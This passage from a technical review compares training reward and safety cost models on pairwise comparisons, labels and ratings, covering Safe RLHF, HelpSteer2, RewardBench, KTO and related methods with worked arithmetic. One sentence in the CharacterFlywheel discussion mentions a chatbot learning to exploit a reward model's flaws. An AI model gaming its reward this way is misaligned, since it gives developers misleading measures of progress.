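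Later work has adopted the idea without resolving these doubts. *ThoughtProbe* uses a classifier's log-odds as a reward, and Fang and colleagues' 2026 survey lists classification, other link functions and direct preference optimisation among the alternatives to the standard Bradley-Terry approach.

### What each use requires

The classifier and the reward model are most alike when someone only wants a ranking. Their purposes differ in how much of the score has to be right:

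| Use | What must be right | Harmless changes to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting items into two classes | Which items lie above the cut-off | Any change that moves no item across the cut-off |
| Choosing the best response to a prompt | The order of the responses to that prompt | Any strictly increasing transformation, even a different one for each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | The gaps between responses to the same prompt | Adding a constant for each prompt |

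Even a perfect set of Bradley-Terry rewards doesn't supply the cut-off a classifier needs. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 give the same 85.7% win rate as confidences of 0.5 and 0.14, although only the first pair is clearly above one half. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* points out that reward models therefore offer no trusted threshold for accepting a response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, recommends testing a reward model on new comparisons, checking its predicted probabilities and examining the behaviour that results from using it, rather than relying on raw scores.

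Reinforcement learning doesn't need a cut-off, but it needs more than the correct order of responses. Training maximises an average, so a large gain for one prompt can outweigh a small loss for another. For example, if an update to the language model raises one response's true reward from 0 to 3 and lowers another's from 6 to 3, the total true reward stays the same. But under the classifier that turned true rewards of 0, 3 and 6 into scores of 0, 1.09 and 3.71, the total score falls by about 1.5. Training on these scores would therefore discourage the update, even though the classifier ranks all the responses correctly.

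The overall scale of the rewards also matters, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, the strength of the penalty. If raters become more careful and their choices more consistent, the fitted Bradley-Terry rewards spread out, and the same β allows larger changes to the language model. However, best-of-N sampling would still choose the same responses.

Sun and colleagues evaluated their reward models only by best-of-N sampling, partly because reinforcement learning for every configuration would have taken too much compute. Their results therefore support using a classifier to select responses, but don't show that its scores are equally good for reinforcement learning.

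## Where does the cut-off between the classes come from?

Comparisons put items in order, but the cut-off has to come from other information. For a classifier, that can be the class prior or a few labels. For a language model, developers can build a cut-off into the reward model by training it on safety labels as well as comparisons.

### Estimating the class prior

The Pcomp estimator needs one number besides the comparisons, the class prior π₊. Feng and colleagues point out that the labeller's discards reveal it. The labeller keeps a share s = 1 − π₊π₋ of all pairs, and solving this for the prior gives

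π₊ = 1/2 ± √(s − 3/4).

If the labeller keeps 84% of pairs, then π₊π₋ = 0.16 and the prior π₊ is either 0.2 or 0.8. Swapping the classes doesn't change the product, so choosing between the two values requires knowing which class is rarer. The calculation also requires the number of pairs the labeller discarded, which a list of winners and losers doesn't include.

The estimate is least reliable when the classes are balanced. With 1,000 pairs, the observed share is typically off by a little over one percentage point. That error moves the estimate by about 0.02 when the prior is 0.2, but when the prior is 0.5 it can move the estimate to 0.38 or 0.62, which is slightly further off than the wrong priors that reduced accuracy in the tests. If the observed share falls below 75%, the formula has no solution.

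The comparisons also put bounds on π₊. Under the Pcomp model, the number of winners per loser ranges from π₋ for certainly negative items to 1/π₊ for certainly positive ones. In the earlier example with 840 pairs, insults had 2.67 winners per loser, so π₊ is at most 1/2.67, or 0.375. Ordinary remarks had 0.84, so π₋ is at most 0.84 and π₊ is at least 0.16. These bounds rule out 0.8 and leave 0.2.

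Both methods rely on a labeller who looks at the true classes. If raters instead compare confidences and keep every pair, s = 1 and the formula gives a prior of 0 or 1. The ratio method also fails. In the earlier example of such raters, insults had 19 winners per loser and ordinary remarks had 0.43, so the prior would have to be both below 0.06 and above 0.57. A contradiction like this is a sign that the Pcomp formula doesn't fit the data.

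With such raters, the prior has to come from another source, such as public health statistics or a random sample of labelled items. About 400 labels are enough to estimate a prior of 0.2 with a typical error of two percentage points. But knowing the prior doesn't show where to cut a ranking if the classes overlap. In the comment example, flagging the top 20% to match the prior would catch all the insults and a third of the sarcastic remarks. It would misclassify 18% of comments, compared with 14% for flagging only the insults.

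### Finding the boundary with a few labels

Suppose someone has sorted 1,000 comments so that every toxic one is above every harmless one. An annotator can find the boundary by first labeling the comment in the middle. If it is toxic, the boundary is further down, and if it is harmless, the boundary is further up. Each label halves the number of possible boundaries, so ten labels are enough.

However, sorting 1,000 comments takes at least 8,500 comparisons. A search without sorting needs fewer. One comment is picked at random, labeled and compared with all the others. If it is toxic, every comment judged more toxic is toxic too, and the search continues among the rest. If 200 of the comments are toxic, this takes about 3,000 comparisons and 13 labels on average. It saves money over labeling all 1,000 comments only if a comparison costs less than about a third as much as a label.

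That would not have been true for the art experts or the caption raters, who took about as long to compare two items as to rate one. *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) considers labels that are more expensive. A materials scientist may need a costly experiment to measure a material's properties but can quickly say which of two recipes looks more promising. A doctor may be able to tell which of two patients is healthier without the surgery that an exact diagnosis would require.

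### When a few questions settle everything

The search above still requires asking about every item. In *Active classification with comparison queries*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) studied when the total number of label and comparison questions can be proportional to log n for n items. They assumed that all answers are correct and that the true classifier is linear, meaning that an item's score f(x) is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant, and the item is positive if the score is above zero.

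With two features, their method labels 30 random items and uses comparisons to find the lowest-scoring positive item, q. Let p and r be two other positive items in the sample. Any item that can be written as q + a(p − q) + b(r − q), with a and b not negative, has the score

f(q) + a(f(p) − f(q)) + b(f(r) − f(q)).

None of these terms is negative, so the item scores at least as high as q and must be positive, and nobody needs to label it. The same reasoning works for negative items. A round takes at most 60 questions and has at least an even chance of classifying half of the remaining items. Without comparisons, the worst case requires labeling nearly all the items.

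With three or more features, comparisons can also fail. Kane and colleagues construct a set of n items in which any one item could be the only positive, and questions about the other items can't reveal whether it is. Each question involves at most two items, so the number of questions has to grow in proportion to n.

They also prove that either of two conditions avoids this problem. If B bits are enough to write down each item's features, the number of questions is roughly proportional to B log n. Alternatively, if no item is very close to the boundary, it is roughly proportional to

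d log(ρ/γ) log n,

where d is the number of features, ρ is the largest distance of any item from the origin and γ is the smallest distance of any item from the boundary. A wide gap around the boundary isn't enough by itself, because d can be as large as n.

Comparisons can greatly reduce the number of questions needed when these conditions hold. Twenty yes-or-no features describe about a million possible items. Learning from labels alone may require labelling every one, while with comparisons the number of questions grows roughly with the square of the number of features.

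Later work replaced these conditions with assumptions about how the data are distributed. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (Hopkins, Kane and Lovett, 2019) shows that for a broad family of distributions, including the normal distribution, the number of questions needed is roughly proportional to d log(1/ε), where ε is the error rate. This requires both comparisons and the freedom to choose which items to ask about. With only one, the number can grow as a power of 1/ε.

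They also study classifiers that never make a mistake but may answer "I don't know". With ten features and only labels to learn from, halving the share of undecided items can take about 23 times as many labels. With comparisons, cutting that share from 1% to 0.5% takes only about a third more questions.

### When some answers are wrong

Labellers make mistakes, and a single wrong label can send a binary search in the wrong direction. Xu and colleagues therefore sort the items using the comparisons they have, divide the list into groups and run the binary search over the groups. At each step, they label several random items from one group and take a majority vote. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains on the resulting labels.

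The number of labels depends on how unreliable they become near the boundary. Xu and colleagues measure this with a number κ, which is at least 1. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of labels is proportional to

(1/ε)^(2κ − 2),

where ε is the share of items on which the result may differ from the best classifier. If labels are clearly better than chance even for borderline items, κ is 1 and only the logarithmic factors remain. If κ is 2, halving ε takes four times as many labels. The number of labels doesn't depend on how complex the classifier is, because the comparisons deal with that part of the problem.

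Xu and colleagues prove that no method can use substantially fewer labels, because comparisons can't help to locate the threshold.

Wrong comparisons do more damage. If a negative item beats a positive one in a share ν of random pairs, even the best cut-off may misclassify a share √ν of the items. With 1% of comparisons wrong, up to 10% of items could end up in the wrong class. For example, suppose raters rank a group of positive items, making up a tenth of all items, just below an equally large group of negative items. Only 2% of random pairs are in the wrong order, but every cut-off misclassifies at least 10% of the items. More labels can't reduce this error if they are used only to choose a cut-off on the same ranking.

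By this measure, a target error of 5% allows only about 0.25% of comparisons to be wrong. The art experts contradicted themselves much more often than that, but many of their inconsistencies may have been between paintings of similar quality, and mistakes between two items of the same class don't count here.

Kane and colleagues' method is even more sensitive to mistakes, because it treats every answer as certain. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) first uses noisy comparisons to build a small set of items whose labels and order are very likely correct, then draws conclusions only from those. With high probability, the resulting classifier never contradicts the best possible one, though it leaves some items undecided. The proof covers raters who give the same wrong answer every time they see a pair, so the method doesn't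 rely on repeating questions.

### A boundary inside the reward model

A reward model's scores can include a different added constant for each prompt, so finding the boundary between safe and unsafe responses to one prompt wouldn't determine the boundary for the next. The model has to learn where the boundary lies from labels on many prompts.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) does this for harmful responses. Annotators first label each response safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm. They then rank the responses to each prompt twice, once by helpfulness and once by harm. The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harm rankings and the safety labels train a cost model, whose score C should be positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones.

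In the harm comparisons, the winner w is the more harmful response and l is the other one. Let s be +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s_w C(w)) − log σ(s_l C(l)).

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and the other two are the logistic loss of an ordinary classifier. If the winner is unsafe with a cost of 1 and the loser is safe with a cost of −1, the loss is 0.13 + 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.75. Adding 2 to both costs doesn't change the first term, but it raises the total to 1.49 because the safe response now has a positive cost. The labels therefore determine the additive constant, which comparisons alone don't determine.

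Dai and colleagues interpret the labels as comparisons too, each with an imagined response exactly on the boundary, whose cost is 0. The probability that a response with cost C is more harmful than this one is σ(C − 0), which is the probability in the label term. In the Rasch model, each label was a comparison with the judge's personal standard, whereas the cost model uses zero as a shared standard for every prompt. This brings back the problem that comparisons were meant to avoid, because stricter annotators would put the zero somewhere else.

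Training then maximises the average reward while trying to keep the average cost at or below a limit. A weight λ on the cost rises while the average is above the limit and falls when it is below. Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this to Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, and the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. But a limit on the average doesn't rule out individual failures. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which is within a limit of 0.

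### Are both rankings and labels necessary?

Without the labels, the cost has no meaningful zero, so λ can't be adjusted automatically and developers have to choose a fixed weight. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as an adjustable one.

They also tried using the output of a safety classifier as the cost, without rankings, and found that it reduced harm much less. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, a companion paper about the dataset, give figures for a similar test. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with Alpaca-7B's:

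| Source of the cost | Wins on harmlessness | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost model trained on rankings and labels | 82.6% | 85.6% |
| Highest probability from 14 harm classifiers | 64.5% | 74.0% |
| Average probability from 14 harm classifiers | 59.1% | 69.4% |

One possible explanation is that a classifier gives two clearly unsafe responses almost the same probability, so the language model gains little by making a very harmful response less harmful. But the test changed more than the rankings, because it also replaced a single cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm. A single classifier trained on the same safe and unsafe labels would have been a better comparison.

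Annotators in the larger version of the dataset agreed on 82% of safety labels but 61% of harm comparisons. This doesn't mean that labels are generally more consistent than comparisons, because two responses to the same prompt are often about equally harmful. The annotators also had to rank every safe response above every unsafe one, so the rankings add information only when both responses have the same label, and those pairs are probably the hardest to agree on.

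### Can rankings push a safe response across the boundary?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the rankings can overwhelm the labels. In their example, two responses are both safe, but the second is slightly more harmful. The first has a fixed cost of −0.9. The second has an unknown cost C₂, and the data contain N comparisons that call it more harmful and K labels that call it safe. The part of the loss that depends on C₂ is

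−N log σ(C₂ + 0.9) − K log σ(−C₂).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

K σ(C₂) = N σ(−0.9 − C₂).

At C₂ = 0, the left side is 0.5K and the right side is 0.289N, so the best value of C₂ is positive, or "unsafe", whenever N is more than 1.73 times K. Pandit and colleagues note that K responses form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Five responses therefore give ten comparisons and five labels, so N/K is 2 and C₂ is about 0.1. They conclude that the problem gets worse as the number of responses grows.

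The algebra is correct, but the example doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues use. Their loss includes both labels with every comparison, so N equals K and C₂ is −0.45, halfway between the first response and the boundary. Adding responses doesn't change the ratio. (Ji and colleagues write the loss with separate averages over pairs and responses. For a response that wins all its comparisons, the ratio is then 2 and C₂ would be 0.12, but this doesn't grow with the number of responses either.)

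The example also depends on keeping the first response's cost at −0.9. If training can change both costs, it can move them to −10 and −5, which satisfies both the labels and the ranking. With ten comparisons and five labels for each response, this reduces the total loss from about 8.6 to 0.1. The labels and the ranking conflict only if something, such as a small model or a short training run, keeps the costs from moving apart.

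A second example in the paper treats the safe response as the winner, but in Safe RLHF the winner is the more harmful response. The example is meant to show that the loss heavily penalises a correct ordering. Correcting the order of the pair gives a loss of 0.44 instead of the reported 12.2.

Another reason rankings and labels can still conflict is that rankings reflect how harmful a response is, while labels reflect how likely it is to count as unsafe. As with toxic comments, these two measures can put the same responses in opposite orders, and then no single score can fully satisfy both.

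### Training the cost model on labels alone

To address this, Pandit and colleagues drop the harm rankings. They fine-tune a language model on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, and use its predicted probability of "unsafe" as the cost. They also replace the adjustable λ with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit.

In a test on 1,000 responses from a model trained with Safe RLHF, the new cost model classified 786 as safe, and human experts agreed about 714 of them. The Safe RLHF cost model classified only 94 as safe, so it must have wrongly flagged more than 600 safe responses. One response it classified as unsafe advised a novelist that a lock can't realistically be picked without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith.

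These results show that the old cost model's boundary was badly placed for this data, but they don't show that the rankings were responsible. Pandit and colleagues also blame the model's sensitivity to alarming words. On Dai and colleagues' test data, the cost models classified 85% to 96% of responses correctly, so the change of data may also have mattered.

Human judges preferred the language model trained with the new method to the Safe RLHF model in about 59% of comparisons for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting each tie as half a win. Pandit and colleagues changed both the cost model and the penalty, so the gain can't be credited to either change alone. Their result seems to contradict the earlier tests, in which rankings and labels together beat classifiers, but those tests used different classifiers and data. A useful experiment would be to train cost models on the same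 responses with labels alone, with rankings and labels, and with extra weight on the labels.

### When a reward model needs a zero

Neither a reward model nor a judge that compares responses directly needs a zero to choose the best of several responses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested a language model as a judge on 7,000 pairs of responses. The model tied 60% of pairs when it scored responses one at a time but only 4% when it compared the two responses, and its choices were more accurate when it compared them.

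Choosing a fixed number of items doesn't require a zero either. If a panel has money for ten grants, the cut-off falls below the tenth-best application, however good or bad the applications are. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) describes a way to decide in such cases whether to ask for a rating or a comparison next. Its criterion assigns no value to learning the average quality of all the items, because that average doesn't affect which ones are chosen.

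A cut-off is needed when "none of these" is a possible answer. If a chatbot generates eight responses and all of them are unsafe, choosing the least harmful one still gives the user an unsafe response. Ji and colleagues suggest checking each response together with the question, rejecting unsafe responses and generating new ones until one passes. Pandit and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score of any response whose cost is above the limit, then pick the response with the highest score. They prove that a large enough penalty keeps the cost close to the limit, provided at least one candidate is safe. If none is safe, the system needs a rule for refusing to answer or passing the question to a person.

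The best cut-off for a filter may not be zero. If the cost is the log-odds that a response is unsafe, zero corresponds to a 50% chance. A developer who considers letting through an unsafe response four times as bad as blocking a safe one should block anything with more than a 20% chance of being unsafe, which means a cost above −1.4. If the cost model was trained on rankings as well as labels, the rankings also affect the scale, so the developer would first have to check on newly labelled responses that a cost of −1.4 corresponds to a 20% chance.

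## Do comparisons train better reward models than labels or ratings?

In the best-matched study so far, reward models learned about equally well from comparisons and from ratings of the same responses, and the best model used both. Responses may not have to come in pairs, since some methods that learn from responses labelled individually as "good" or "bad" do as well as direct preference optimisation (DPO), though not with every language model.

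### Ranked tasks and right-or-wrong tasks

An early study seemed to give comparisons a clear advantage. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, trained Anthropic's language models, which had 13 million to 52 billion parameters, in two ways. Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce good examples. Preference modelling trains it to score the good example in each pair above the bad one. The results depended on the task:

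| Kind of task | Tasks | Preference model compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked | Picking the better of two summaries, the most sensible continuation of a story, or the more pleasant of two situations | Much better, and the advantage often grew with model size |
| Right or wrong | Finding a program that passes its tests, filling in a missing word, and four kinds of moral judgement | About the same |

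The difference may come from how quality varies in the data. If answers are either right or wrong, every good example is worth imitating, but if quality is a matter of degree, the better of two summaries can still be poor. For example, if the quality of summaries is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the winners of random pairs average 67, and so does a model that imitates them perfectly. A preference model can learn from the same pairs what makes a 95 better than a 67. Askell and colleagues note that one could imitate only the very best examples, but that this leaves much less data.

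The result for right-or-wrong tasks may also depend on the amount of data. Anthropic's code models had already seen millions of Python files, which made imitation hard to improve on. Askell and colleagues mention a study of mathematics problems that had only thousands of training examples. In that study, judging answers right or wrong improved faster with more data than imitation did.

These results don't show that comparisons are better than labels, because Askell and colleagues used pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss for both kinds of task. Their baseline was imitation, not a reward model trained on labels.

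Another of their experiments comes closer to the question. Before fine-tuning on a small set of comparisons, they trained preference models on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. In one version, the model learned to score each winner above its loser. In the other, it saw one text at a time and learned to prefer the tag "good" to the tag "bad" for a winner, and the reverse for a loser. If f(a) is the score of text a with the "good" tag minus its score with the "bad" tag, the loss for a pair is

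log(1 + exp(−f(w))) + log(1 + exp(f(l))).

Training first as a naive classifier gave higher accuracy than training first on detailed rankings, by about 5 percentage points after fine-tuning on 500 pairs and 2 points after 5,000. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model that has learned a detailed ranking on one website has to unlearn it when the next task ranks texts differently.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

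In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test at NVIDIA. Annotators saw two responses to a prompt and rated each on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both responses.

Three to five annotators compared most pairs, and their raw agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, averaged them, and dropped pairs that still showed wide disagreement or no overall preference. This left about 7,100 pairs, with a kappa of 0.878. The kappa for the helpfulness ratings was 0.791. The higher kappa for comparisons doesn't show that comparing is more reliable than rating, because the filtering favoured agreement.

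Comparisons can separate responses that get the same score on a five-point scale. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5% still had a consistent preference. Some of this may be chance, because annotators had to choose. If three annotators see no difference and each pick one response at random as "slightly better", all three agree 25% of the time. With four such annotators, at least three agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three always do.

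Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on each kind of data. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response:

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
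| Comparisons, with a margin for stronger preferences | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with the loss weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings of helpfulness, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

A score near 93 on a test of this size has a standard error of about half a point, so the gap between 93.0 and 92.7 could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than using all the information in it. The two formats also seem to complement each other, since training on ratings and then on comparisons gave the best result in the table. However, the same annotators rated the responses just before comparing them, so the comparisons may partly reflect the ratings.

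Weights and margins use the strength of a preference differently. Weighting counts a "much better" judgement as three ordinary comparisons, while the margin, which Meta used for Llama 2, requires a larger gap between the two scores. If the winner already leads by 2 points, the gradient widening the gap has a magnitude of 0.12 under the ordinary loss, 0.36 under the weighted loss, and 0.73 under the loss with a margin of 3. The margin therefore puts more pressure on the model to widen gaps that are already large enough to predict the winner.

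In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry models trained less well on ratings converted into comparisons than on comparisons collected directly. They suspect that people who rate responses individually have different expectations from people who compare them.

Models trained on ratings have a practical advantage when developers need a cut-off. Their scores mostly stay within the range of the ratings, here 0 to 4, so developers can discard every response below a fixed score. The best comparison-trained model's scores have no fixed zero and ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench.

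### When the strength of a preference is only noise

Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove in *When Less Is More* that discarding the strength of preferences can improve a ranking. In their model, each comparison has a winner and a strength from 1 to K. Which item wins depends on the gap between the items' true scores. Given the winner, the strength has the same distribution whatever the gap, so it adds no information about the ranking.

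For example, suppose the better of two items wins 60% of the time, and the strength of the preference is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, whichever item wins. Counting each win as +1 and each loss as −1 gives an average of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.98. Multiplying each win or loss by its strength gives an average of 0.34 with a standard deviation of 1.84. The second average is smaller relative to its standard deviation, so using strengths takes about 22% more comparisons to be equally reliable.

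The proof covers rankings made by adding up wins or strengths, with no ties and a large enough number of comparisons. In simulations with two items, graded comparisons sometimes did better when data were scarce. A maximum likelihood fit of the same model would ignore the strengths, so the result is a reason to check whether strengths are informative before adding them up.

In the HelpSteer2 data, stronger preferences clearly went with larger gaps in helpfulness between responses. When annotators strongly preferred one response, its helpfulness rating was 3 or 4 points higher in 93.4% of cases, while slight preferences most often went with a difference of 1 point. This contradicts the assumption that strength is unrelated to the gap, and may be why weighting by strength raised the RewardBench score.

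The strength of a preference can even change which item should rank higher. In the Pell Grant example, graded comparisons could partly show how much more the minority gains than the majority loses. Xu and colleagues' model rules out such cases because, in it, the strength of a win has the same distribution whichever item wins.

### Newer benchmarks

High scores on RewardBench turned out to be a poor guide to other tests. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* excludes it from one of its averages because of known data contamination, which occurs when test material gets into training data. These are scores for models from 2024 and 2025 on RewardBench and three other tests. PPE has one part on human preferences and another on correctness, and RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness:

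| Model | RewardBench | PPE, preferences | PPE, correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, trained on comparisons | 93.8 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 60.2 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, trained on ratings | 92.0 | 59.3 | 60.8 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek, Bradley-Terry scores | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek, reads both responses | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 |
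| DeepSeek, critique and rating | 86.9 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 |

Skywork-Reward led on RewardBench but came last on both parts of PPE. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that its training data included judgements by GPT-4, which might have helped it on the parts of RewardBench that also relied on GPT-4's judgement. In RewardBench's category of difficult chats, Skywork-Reward beat their best model by 91.4 to 85.7. It was 11 to 19 points ahead on the parts that relied on GPT-4, but the two models were within 2.2 points of each other on the parts where humans had decided which response was better.

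The small differences between ratings and comparisons on RewardBench may not carry over to other tests. Among the three 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek models, the Bradley-Terry model, which learns from comparisons, was best on both parts of PPE, but the rating model was far ahead on RMB.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also tested adding labels to comparisons. Each response in a pair is labeled "good", "normal" or "bad", and training moves the model's predicted quality ratings into the matching part of the scale. Across four model sizes, adding the labels raised the average score on the three newer tests by 0.3 to 1.0 points but lowered RewardBench scores by 0.2 to 2.4 points. The labels also gave the model's scores a more absolute meaning.

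### Scoring one response or reading two

"Pairwise" can describe a model's training data or its input when in use. *PaTaRM* (2025) points out that a Bradley-Terry model learns from pairs but can score a single response, whereas many generative judges always need two responses.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in production, describes two kinds of model trained on the same preferences. One scores each response separately, and the other compares two responses and predicts which one people will prefer. The developers use the separate scores for reinforcement learning and both models to measure progress. A chatbot that has learned to exploit one model's flaws is less likely to get misleadingly good results from both.

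Reward models are sometimes more accurate when they see both options together. In *ReinDriveGen* (2026), which generates images of unusual driving scenes, a model that compared two images predicted preferences more accurately than one that scored them separately, with both built on the same image model. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, a model that read both responses and named the better one did worse than one that scored them separately. It scored 90.0, or 88.1 when it also had to explain its choice.

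Separate scores are also more practical for reinforcement learning. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a study of image generation, found that models often changed their verdict when the two images swapped places. Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation, and checking both orders doubles it. The study's method therefore learns from pairs but scores each image separately during reinforcement learning.

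### Turning ratings into differences

Developers who have ratings can still train on pairs by subtracting one rating from another. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines when this helps. It assumes that a rating is the sum of a part the reward model can learn, a part that depends only on the prompt, and random noise. Annotators may be stricter about some topics, for example. Subtracting the ratings of two responses to the same prompt removes the part that depends only on the prompt, as the Bradley-Terry loss does.

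However, subtraction also removes useful information. Suppose quality depends only on accuracy, with a true weight of 1, and annotators rate two responses to each prompt. Accuracy has a variance of 3 between prompts and 1 within a prompt. If annotators use the same standard for every prompt, training on ratings and training on differences both recover the weight on average. But training on differences needs eight times as many prompts for the same precision, because it can't use the variation between prompts, which is most of the variation in accuracy.

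Now suppose annotators are stricter on prompts whose answers are usually accurate, and take off half a point for each extra point of a prompt's average accuracy. The covariance between accuracy and rating is then 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 instead of 4. Ordinary regression on the ratings gives a weight of 2.5/4, or 0.625, however much data there is, while regression on differences still gives 1.

Lee and colleagues prove a similar trade-off for reward models that are weighted sums of features, with neither method always better. When training selects from a finite list of reward functions, their guarantee for ratings, unlike the one for differences, includes an error that more data doesn't reduce. They also point to mixed results in practice. Pairing helped in studies of mathematical reasoning and speech quality, but neither approach was consistently better in the Atari experiments of Christiano and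 colleagues.

### Learning from a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down

Chatbot users can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, which is easier than comparing two. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a language model directly on such clicks. It borrows from prospect theory, the economic theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

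KTO uses the same implicit reward r as DPO. Apart from adjustable weights, the loss is σ(z − r) for a good response and σ(r − z) for a bad one. The reference point z comes from the model's log-ratios on other responses in the same batch. Since the loss can't exceed 1, it is nearly flat for responses that the model gets badly wrong. If a good response has a reward 10 points below z, the slope is only about 0.00005, so the response has almost no effect on training. This helps if the response was labeled good by mistake, but if the label is correct, the model learns almost nothing from its error.

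Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, instead treat r as the log-odds of an ordinary classifier that should call good responses positive and bad ones negative. They prove that its loss is always larger than the DPO loss, much as the loss of Sun and colleagues' classifier is never smaller than the Bradley-Terry loss. Let u be the reward of a good response and v the reward of a bad response to the same prompt. The classifier's loss on the two is

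log(1 + exp(−u)) + log(1 + exp(v)) = log(1 + exp(−u) + exp(v) + exp(v − u)).

The DPO loss, log(1 + exp(v − u)), lacks the positive terms exp(−u) and exp(v) found in the classifier's loss, so making the classifier's loss small also makes the DPO loss small. The two losses may still have different minima, because a classifier also has to get the level of each reward right.

That requirement can make the classifier's loss much larger. If u is 1 and v is −1, the DPO loss is 0.13 and the classifier's loss is 0.63. If u is 11 and v is 9, the gap and the DPO loss are unchanged, but the classifier's loss is 9.0 because the bad response has a high reward. Jung and colleagues therefore subtract a shift δ from every reward. The extra terms become exp(δ − u) and exp(v − δ). Their product doesn't depend on δ, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at δ = (u + v)/2. In the second example, a shift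 of 10 brings the classifier's loss back to 0.63.

Without pairs, nobody knows this midpoint for each prompt. Jung and colleagues use one shift for all prompts, halfway between the average rewards of good and bad responses, but it can't suit every prompt. If half the pairs have rewards of 11 and 9 and the other half have 1 and −1, the shift is 5 and every pair has a loss of about 4.0.

### Good and bad responses to different prompts

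The proof also assumes that the good and bad responses answer the same prompts. If a chatbot is good at writing and poor at programming, most thumbs-ups will be for writing and most thumbs-downs for programming. To correct for this, Jung and colleagues train a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether the response got a thumbs-up. They then weight each bad response by

P(thumbs-up | q) / P(thumbs-down | q).

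Suppose a chatbot gets equal numbers of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. Writing makes up 80% of the thumbs-ups and 20% of the thumbs-downs, and programming makes up the rest. Giving each bad piece of writing a weight of 4 and each bad program a weight of 1/4 makes the weighted thumbs-downs 80% writing too. But a thousand thumbs-downs weighted this way are only about as informative as 308 equally weighted ones, and programming, where the chatbot most needs to improve, counts for less.

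Jung and colleagues tested the method on StableLM-2 and Mistral, two small open language models, with GPT-4 as the judge. When every prompt had a good and a bad response, the plain classifier did worse than DPO. On Anthropic's dataset, KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO. With the shift, the classifier came close to DPO overall and did better than DPO in two of the four combinations of model and dataset.

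They then simulated user clicks, counting responses with a helpfulness score of 5 as thumbs-up and all others as thumbs-down. With StableLM-2, these were the win rates against GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 12.2% |
| With the shift | 13.8% |
| With reweighted prompts | 14.8% |
| With both | 16.2% |

The full method beat the version without reweighting for both language models on all three datasets of simulated clicks, while KTO failed to improve StableLM-2 on two of them. How the reweighting is done matters, though. When Jung and colleagues reweighted the good responses instead of the bad ones, they got the best result of all on one dataset but did worse than with no reweighting on another. Real users may also click for reasons that a helpfulness score doesn't reflect.

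### Comparing the distributions of good and bad responses

DPO, KTO and the classifier all lower the probability of bad responses, but none of them specifies what distribution of responses the language model should end up with if people don't follow the assumed preference model. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, choose a definite target, the distribution p₊ of good responses. They assume that the labelled responses come from the original language model π₀ and that the same share t is good for every prompt. Then

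π₀ = t p₊ + (1 − t) p₋,

where p₋ is the distribution of bad responses. This is the same kind of mixture as in Pcomp. If the new model π were equal to p₊, the bad responses would have to follow

p̃ = (π₀ − tπ) / (1 − t).

Training uses the log-odds log(π/p̃) to tell good responses from bad ones. Writing E₊ and E₋ for averages over good and bad responses, the loss is

E₊[log(1 + p̃/π)] + E₋[log(1 + π/p̃)].

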